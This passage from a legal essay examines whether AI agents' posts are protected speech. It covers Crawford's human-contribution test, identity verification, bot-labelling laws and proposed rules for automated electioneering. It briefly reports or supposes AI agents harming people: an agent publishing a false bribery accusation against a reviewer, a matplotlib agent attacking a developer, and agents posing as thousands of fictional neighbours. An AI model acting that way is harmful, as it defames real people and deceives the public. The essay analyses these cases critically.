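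Anthropic has already acted on a much weaker statement. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and interviewed the model about this. The model expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections, Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. In February, the company launched a public newsletter for the model's essays. Anthropic said that it would review the essays before posting them but not edit them, and that the model did not speak for the company. It also said it remained uncertain about its models' moral status and presented the newsletter as an experiment, so it was not conceding that Claude has a right to publish.

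The exchange is weak evidence that Opus 3 had anything at stake, because a model trained to be agreeable will usually accept a friendly suggestion. The newsletter is a defensible precaution even so, since it takes very little to run and harms nobody if the model had no interest in it. That reasoning does not extend to an agent that publishes accusations about strangers, because the accusations can harm them.

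### Should the law ever recognise such an interest?

The strongest case against an AI agent having its own speech interest is in a lecture by Alexander Tsesis, a constitutional scholar at Florida State University, published in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026). Tsesis argues that the Declaration of Independence based rights on human nature and that the founders thought free speech belonged to conscious people who govern themselves together. He says language models fall outside the First Amendment because they imitate the form of speech without understanding it. He fears that judges would otherwise apply strict scrutiny to ordinary rules, such as those on labels, safety and election deepfakes.

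Tsesis relies on both humanity and consciousness, but a conscious machine would have only the second. It would have a claim if consciousness is the reason for the right, but its consciousness would be irrelevant if the reason is being human. The founders' views can't settle this because, as Tsesis says, none of them imagined extending free speech to machines. Denying rights to the machine also wouldn't remove the obstacle to regulation that worries him, because on the theory of Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, courts would apply strict scrutiny to many of the same rules for the readers' sake. The historian Anne Twitty pressed him about readers at the same event, pointing out that the abolitionists he admires also fought for the public's right to hear when their opponents tried to keep antislavery writing out of the mail.

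Pope Leo XIV gave a different reason on October 30, 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. This concern doesn't depend on any view about machine consciousness. An operator who could say that the agent was exercising its own rights would have a new way to avoid blame, and Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot's answer shows that the concern is realistic.

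Peter Salib denies that AI output is protected speech but favours giving advanced AI systems some rights. According to AI Frontiers, he and Goldstein argue that such systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. An agent with money would have something to lose by breaking the law, whether or not it was conscious. Their argument and the Pope's are less opposed than they seem, because both are about who answers for harm. But Salib and Goldstein's argument does not extend to speech, because a court could take property from an agent that defamed someone, whereas a right to speak would only give the agent a defence.

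AI Frontiers, which argues that legislatures should keep their options open, also raises the problem of copies. If each copy of an agent had a vote, a company could make a million copies and might then control an election. A right to be heard would create a similar problem on the novelist's forum, where a thousand identical agents could each demand a turn. Before recognising a speech interest, a court would have to decide whether identical copies share one interest or each have their own.

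### Why the operator might be the wrong representative

Even if these doubts were resolved and the novelist's agent did have an interest in speaking, the novelist would not automatically be entitled to assert it. An agent's operator has the most power to silence it, because the operator can rewrite its character, delete its posts or switch it off. An operator who tells a court that the agent must be free to speak, while keeping the power to erase it for saying the wrong thing, is defending their own choice of message.

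An agent's interests could also conflict with its operator's over a particular post. The matplotlib agent apologised to Shambaugh long before its operator did. If it had any stake in what it published, it might have had as much stake in the apology as in the attack. TomWikiAssist objected to questions about its operator's identity, which was convenient for the operator, Bryan Jacobs, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the objection served any purpose of the agent's own.

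Courts have faced this problem with animals. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), PETA claimed the copyright in a photograph on behalf of Naruto, a macaque who had pressed the shutter of a photographer's camera in Indonesia. The law sometimes lets a "next friend" sue for someone who can't go to court alone, such as a child, but the next friend must be truly dedicated to that individual's interests. PETA settled with the photographer, without Naruto as a party, and then tried to drop the appeal. The Ninth Circuit refused to dismiss the appeal, ruled against Naruto and complained that PETA seemed to be using him as an "unwitting pawn".

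The novelist would be in a worse position than PETA, which wasn't being sued. If the reviewer claimed damages for the accusation of bribery, the novelist's best defence would be that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would write, and the easiest way to show good faith would be to shut the agent down. No lawyer could properly make that case for the novelist while also representing the agent. A court that took the agent's interest seriously would have to appoint someone independent to represent it, as courts may for a child whose interests conflict with the parents'. That person might well decide that the agent would be better off withdrawing the accusation.

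## Proposed rules for operators of agents that post at scale

No American court has recognised a speech interest belonging to an agent, so anyone challenging a law on agents' posts will have to rely on a person's rights, often the operator's. The more agents post, the more it matters how much of their output an operator may defend this way. The three-word instruction that led the novelist's agent to write forty-one posts could also start a thousand agents writing.

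### The human-contribution test

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, proposed that operators be allowed to claim free speech protection only for output that contains a human expressive contribution. A court would look at what the person contributed and how predictably the output followed from it. Crawford expects operators to challenge ordinary rules on elections and consumer protection by calling their machines' output speech. She thinks that without a test like hers, judges would have to work out whether a swarm of agents has a viewpoint, and whose it is.

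She borrowed both factors from the US Copyright Office. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, concluded that prompts alone did not make a user the author, given the technology then available. To illustrate, the Office asked an AI system for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system determined the cat's breed and pose and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office reasoned that a prompt supplies an idea and the system determines how to express it, and it compared revising a prompt and trying again to re-rolling dice.

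Crawford applies her test to four cases:

- A journalist drafts an opinion piece and has an AI system tighten the prose, suggest headlines and check the grammar. The piece is her speech, because she made the argument and the tool did roughly what she expected.
- An artist runs hundreds of prompts, picks some of the unpredictable results and arranges them into one work. Only the selection and arrangement count as the artist's speech.
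- A campaign operative sets a swarm of agents to write, post and optimise thousands of messages. She contributes nothing to any particular message and could not have predicted it from her general goal, so none of them is her speech.
- A website that imitates a local newspaper publishes hundreds of AI-written articles a day after nominal human review. A court would presume that they are not the owner's speech unless the owner could show that reviewers had made real editorial choices.

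The artist's case closely follows copyright practice. Kristina Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and made its pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

Crawford adds presumptions to protect people who cannot afford a long lawsuit. In ordinary cases, a court could start by presuming that a person is speaking. For borderline cases, she suggests a safe harbour for anyone who shows a meaningful contribution, for instance with chat logs, successive prompts or edited drafts. That person would count as the speaker unless the other side proved that the human role was too remote or a pretence. The court would presume that no person is speaking if the output appears faster than anyone could oversee, or comes entirely from automated, high-level commands. An operator could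 rebut this by showing that the system followed detailed human criteria and that people audited the results. Allowing that rebuttal fits Justice Barrett's distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

The accusation the novelist's agent made against the reviewer fails on both factors. The forty posts praising the novel are harder to classify, because the novelist wrote none of them but could be confident they would be favourable. Crawford's campaign operative could also predict whom her agents would support, yet Crawford calls their messages unpredictable, apparently because she could not predict their particular words and claims. That is a strict standard for political speech, because the speaker often cares most about which side the messages take.

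The novelist could pass the test by reading the agent's drafts, rewriting some and choosing which to post. The records would then bring the posts within the safe harbour. But if the novelist had approved the accusation, the reviewer's lawyer could use the same records to show that the novelist had read it.

### Where copyright is a poor guide

Wrongly denying protection to AI-generated work does more harm in free speech law than in copyright. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney to make a picture that won a competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not disclaim the parts Midjourney had generated, but he could still exhibit it. If a court wrongly decided that a picture was nobody's speech, a state might be able to ban it.

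Copyright also has to divide a work into parts, because it gives people ownership of what they made. The law professor Daniel Gervais, whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, imagines going to a gallery to find a picture of an elephant at sunset. Finding one doesn't make him its author, but if he hung it in his window to protest the ivory trade, the First Amendment would protect the display. The Office rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that a user becomes the author by accepting the machine's output. In free speech law, however, adopting someone else's work is a normal way to speak. People recite poems they didn't write and carry signs their friends painted, and the parade organisers in *Hurley* had not made the floats.

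Crawford's treatment of the artist is therefore hard to defend outside copyright. If a city took one of the pictures off a gallery wall because of its political message, it would be a poor defense to say that the artist's speech was only in the arrangement.

Predictability is also a less settled part of copyright law than Crawford's test suggests. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes the U.S. Copyright Office as saying the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". The Office accepts that a photographer can own a picture of a wild animal that happened to step into the frame. Its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed after Allen sued, says that randomness does not itself prevent registration, but treats it as evidence of how much Midjourney had contributed.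 This approach may change, because Allen's challenge was still before the court in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The Office also told the court that the case did not concern newer models, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English.

In free speech law, an unpredictable method can serve a clear message. Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that the First Amendment should cover a bot even if its creator doesn't know what it will post next. Suppose a company pollutes a river, and a protester sets up an agent to publish a mock apology on its behalf every hour, each with a different absurd excuse. Nobody could predict the excuses, and the protester might never read most of them, but any visitor would understand the point. Crawford's test could protect the protester's design but not the individual apologies,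 even though the apologies are what the company would want a friendly legislature to ban.

This argument is much weaker for the campaign operative. The protester uses variety to make one point, whereas the operative's agents try out thousands of claims and keep those that get the best response, so the audience determines what the campaign says through its clicks. That resembles the social media feeds that Judge Davila found inexpressive because they reflected users' interests back to them. Crawford probably reaches the right result about the operative, but the better reason is that nobody on the campaign chose what to say, rather than that the words were hard to predict.

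### Proving that one is human

Crawford's test requires somebody to find out how a text was produced. Becca Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues in her Lawfare article *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* (2026) that this burden would fall mostly on people. She accepts that a court can examine the prompts and edits in a single lawsuit, but a platform with millions of posts usually has only the text.

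The available tools do not establish who is responsible for a post. A text classifier estimates whether a passage resembles a model's writing, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Classifiers also wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. A provenance record can show that an AI tool changed a file, but not who is responsible for the contents. A personhood credential proves that a real and unique person holds an account, but not that this person wrote or approved a given post.

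Branum predicts that institutions will therefore check whether a person is present and treat that as a substitute for authorship. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, says it has verified nearly 18 million people by scanning their irises. Such checks create records that can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach might have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents that users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

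Branum's legal argument starts from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. Because minors have no right to see the material, the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Branum fears that a state could use the same reasoning to let only verified humans post on social media. If the First Amendment doesn't protect machine output, the state could say that it was regulating machines and only incidentally burdening people. The analogy is strained, as she partly acknowledges, because Texas was regulating one kind of sexual material and this law would affect speech on every subject. But she is right that denying machine output protection would give the state an argument it doesn't have now.

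Crawford's presumptions answer some of this. Someone who posts at an ordinary pace would count as a speaker from the start, and anyone a prosecutor challenged could produce drafts. That helps in court, but it doesn't help a platform sort posts before anyone sues. The safe harbour also favours people who use AI over people who don't, because a chatbot usually keeps a record of the conversation, while a person who types straight into a comment box may have nothing to show.

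Drafts can also identify their author. Allen weakened his application to the Copyright Office by refusing to hand over his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. An anonymous critic of the police who refused to hand over drafts might lose protection for the criticism.

The reversed presumption for high-volume accounts carries the greatest risk. California once required veterans to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government before they could receive a tax exemption. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against the state because people who have to prove that their speech is lawful will avoid some lawful speech. During a flood, twenty volunteers who share an account might post hundreds of warnings a day, and the account would look automated to outsiders. It would be fairer to make the government first produce evidence that nobody was overseeing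 the account. The operator could then answer with records that only a judge would see.

### Bot labels

A law that only requires automated accounts to identify themselves leaves their operators free to post. California passed one in 2018. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable, and the law does not itself let private individuals sue. It took effect in July 2019 and was the first such state law, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*.

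The novelist's agent was certainly encouraging purchases, but someone who types "promote my book" without thinking about labels does not intend to mislead anyone about the agent's identity. The law was written for people who set out to deceive, so it does not cover careless operators, who are likely to be more common now that agents choose their own methods. A label would also have done little for the reviewer, since a false accusation of bribery can be damaging even when it comes from a declared bot.

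Lamo and Calo were mostly concerned with broader proposals to make every bot identify itself everywhere. Such a rule would compel speech, which courts often allow in advertising. A state may require advertisers to make disclosures reasonably related to preventing deception, and the Supreme Court has upheld disclaimers on campaign advertisements. But Lamo and Calo found no comparable reason to make an artist disclose a bot when the work depends on readers wondering whether a person is behind it.

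Lamo and Calo also doubted that labels would solve the problems that worried legislators. A thousand labeled bots can still inflate a politician's following, push a topic onto a list of trends or bury a discussion in nonsense. This objection is weaker if platforms use the labels, for example by leaving labeled bots out of their trend counts. But Lamo and Calo warned that a foreign government could use the same labels to block every bot.

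Their best objection is that enforcing a labelling rule could unmask anonymous human speakers. They imagine an account that posts eccentric criticism of a local politician up for re-election. The politician suspects it is a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who has to find out who runs the account. If the critic is human, they have broken no law but have lost their anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets partly to protect people like this critic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* adds that careless labelling rules could lead platforms to take down lawful posts by people.

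In 2019 Lamo and Calo could still call the problem manageable, because a person could usually prove they were human by holding a conversation. Conversation no longer proves this, so their objection is stronger now. They suggested that a trusted third party could confirm that an account was human without naming its owner, and that the law could punish people who falsely report someone as a bot. They preferred separate rules for particular harms, starting with commercial bots, because courts give advertising less protection than political argument. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, similarly advises legislators to expand the commercial half of California's law so that it does not appear to target political content.

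Newer disclosure laws tend to apply to businesses that regulators can easily identify. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot to consumers who might reasonably take it for a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule for companion chatbots. Branum points out that a law about a known chatbot provider does not require anyone to decide whether an unknown speaker is human. But because these laws cover known providers, they do little about a private person whose agents post on other people's sites. California's AB 410 would have revised the 2018 bot law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

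A labeling requirement can be unconstitutional if the label is intrusive enough. *Kohls v. Bonta* concerned a California law on deceptive election material that required a label even on parody. A federal judge objected in 2024 that the label would fill the screen in some videos and obscure the joke, and struck the law down in 2025. A rule requiring a line on an account's profile saying that an agent writes the posts would be much easier to defend.

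### Three rules and a ban on automated electioneering

Crawford opens her essay by imagining that Stephen Thaler, who sought copyright for his machine's picture, tells the machine to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". In her scenario, a state responds by banning autonomous AI electioneering. Suppose the ban prohibits using an agent, in the two months before an election, to publish any message about a candidate that a person hasn't approved. The campaign operative, whose agents have posted 5,000 messages, challenges the law.

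| Rule | What the operative may claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | All 5,000 messages | The ban probably fails |
| Protection for what she adopts | The messages she wrote, chose or approved | The ban probably survives |
| Protection through readers' interests | Only the rights of people who want the messages | It depends on which readers lose something |

Under full protection, a court would apply strict scrutiny because the ban singles out messages about candidates. The operative would probably win by arguing that a label would do less damage to political debate. The state could still limit how often any automated account posts, whatever the subject, and prosecute fraud. The great advantage of this rule is that nobody needs to prove who wrote what. But it gives the strongest protection in American law to messages that no person has read, and it most benefits whoever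 can afford the most agents. Crawford also worries about *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Read broadly, that decision could cover nearly everything an agent does.

The second rule would protect only what an operator adopts, meaning what they knowingly put forward as their own. It is broader than Crawford's test, because a person can adopt a text without writing any of it. It would fully protect the artist's pictures and a machine-written argument that a voter read and reposted. The ban would restrict little adopted speech, since it already exempts approved messages. A court might still ask whether the state had a good reason to make people approve messages one at a time.

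It is hard to decide what counts as approval. The operative could select all 5,000 messages and click once. Branum describes a campaign volunteer who told an agent weeks ago to promote a candidate and has left it to write and post on its own. Neither person has adopted a particular message in any useful sense, but a court would need to say how closely someone must read a message to adopt it. The second rule alone might also let a state silence agents that criticise the governor and spare those that praise the governor, a weakness it shares with Salib's theory.

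The third rule avoids that problem because readers could challenge a one-sided ban. Its answer is less clear when a ban treats all candidates alike. Suppose an agent reads council contracts every night and sends its subscribers a list of payments to candidates' companies. The ban would deprive subscribers of a list they asked for. If nobody else had noticed a payment, subscribers couldn't read about it elsewhere, so it falls outside Crawford's argument that readers don't need AI output because it recombines human writing they can generally find elsewhere. The operative's readers have a weaker claim. If her agents pose as 5,000 worried neighbours, readers have at least as much interest in learning that the neighbours don't exist as in reading their posts. She would also need a court's permission to speak for those readers, whom she is trying to deceive.

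The second and third rules work better together. Operators could defend as their own speech only the messages they had adopted, and readers could challenge a law that favoured one side or cut off something they had asked for. This resembles Branum's proposal that courts ask whose rights a law burdens and whether the state can justify the burden. A state could then require human approval for agents' campaign messages if it applied the rule to every candidate and exempted services that people had signed up for. The state should have to prove that nobody had approved the messages before it could punish an operator, so that anonymous critics would not have to come forward to prove they were human.
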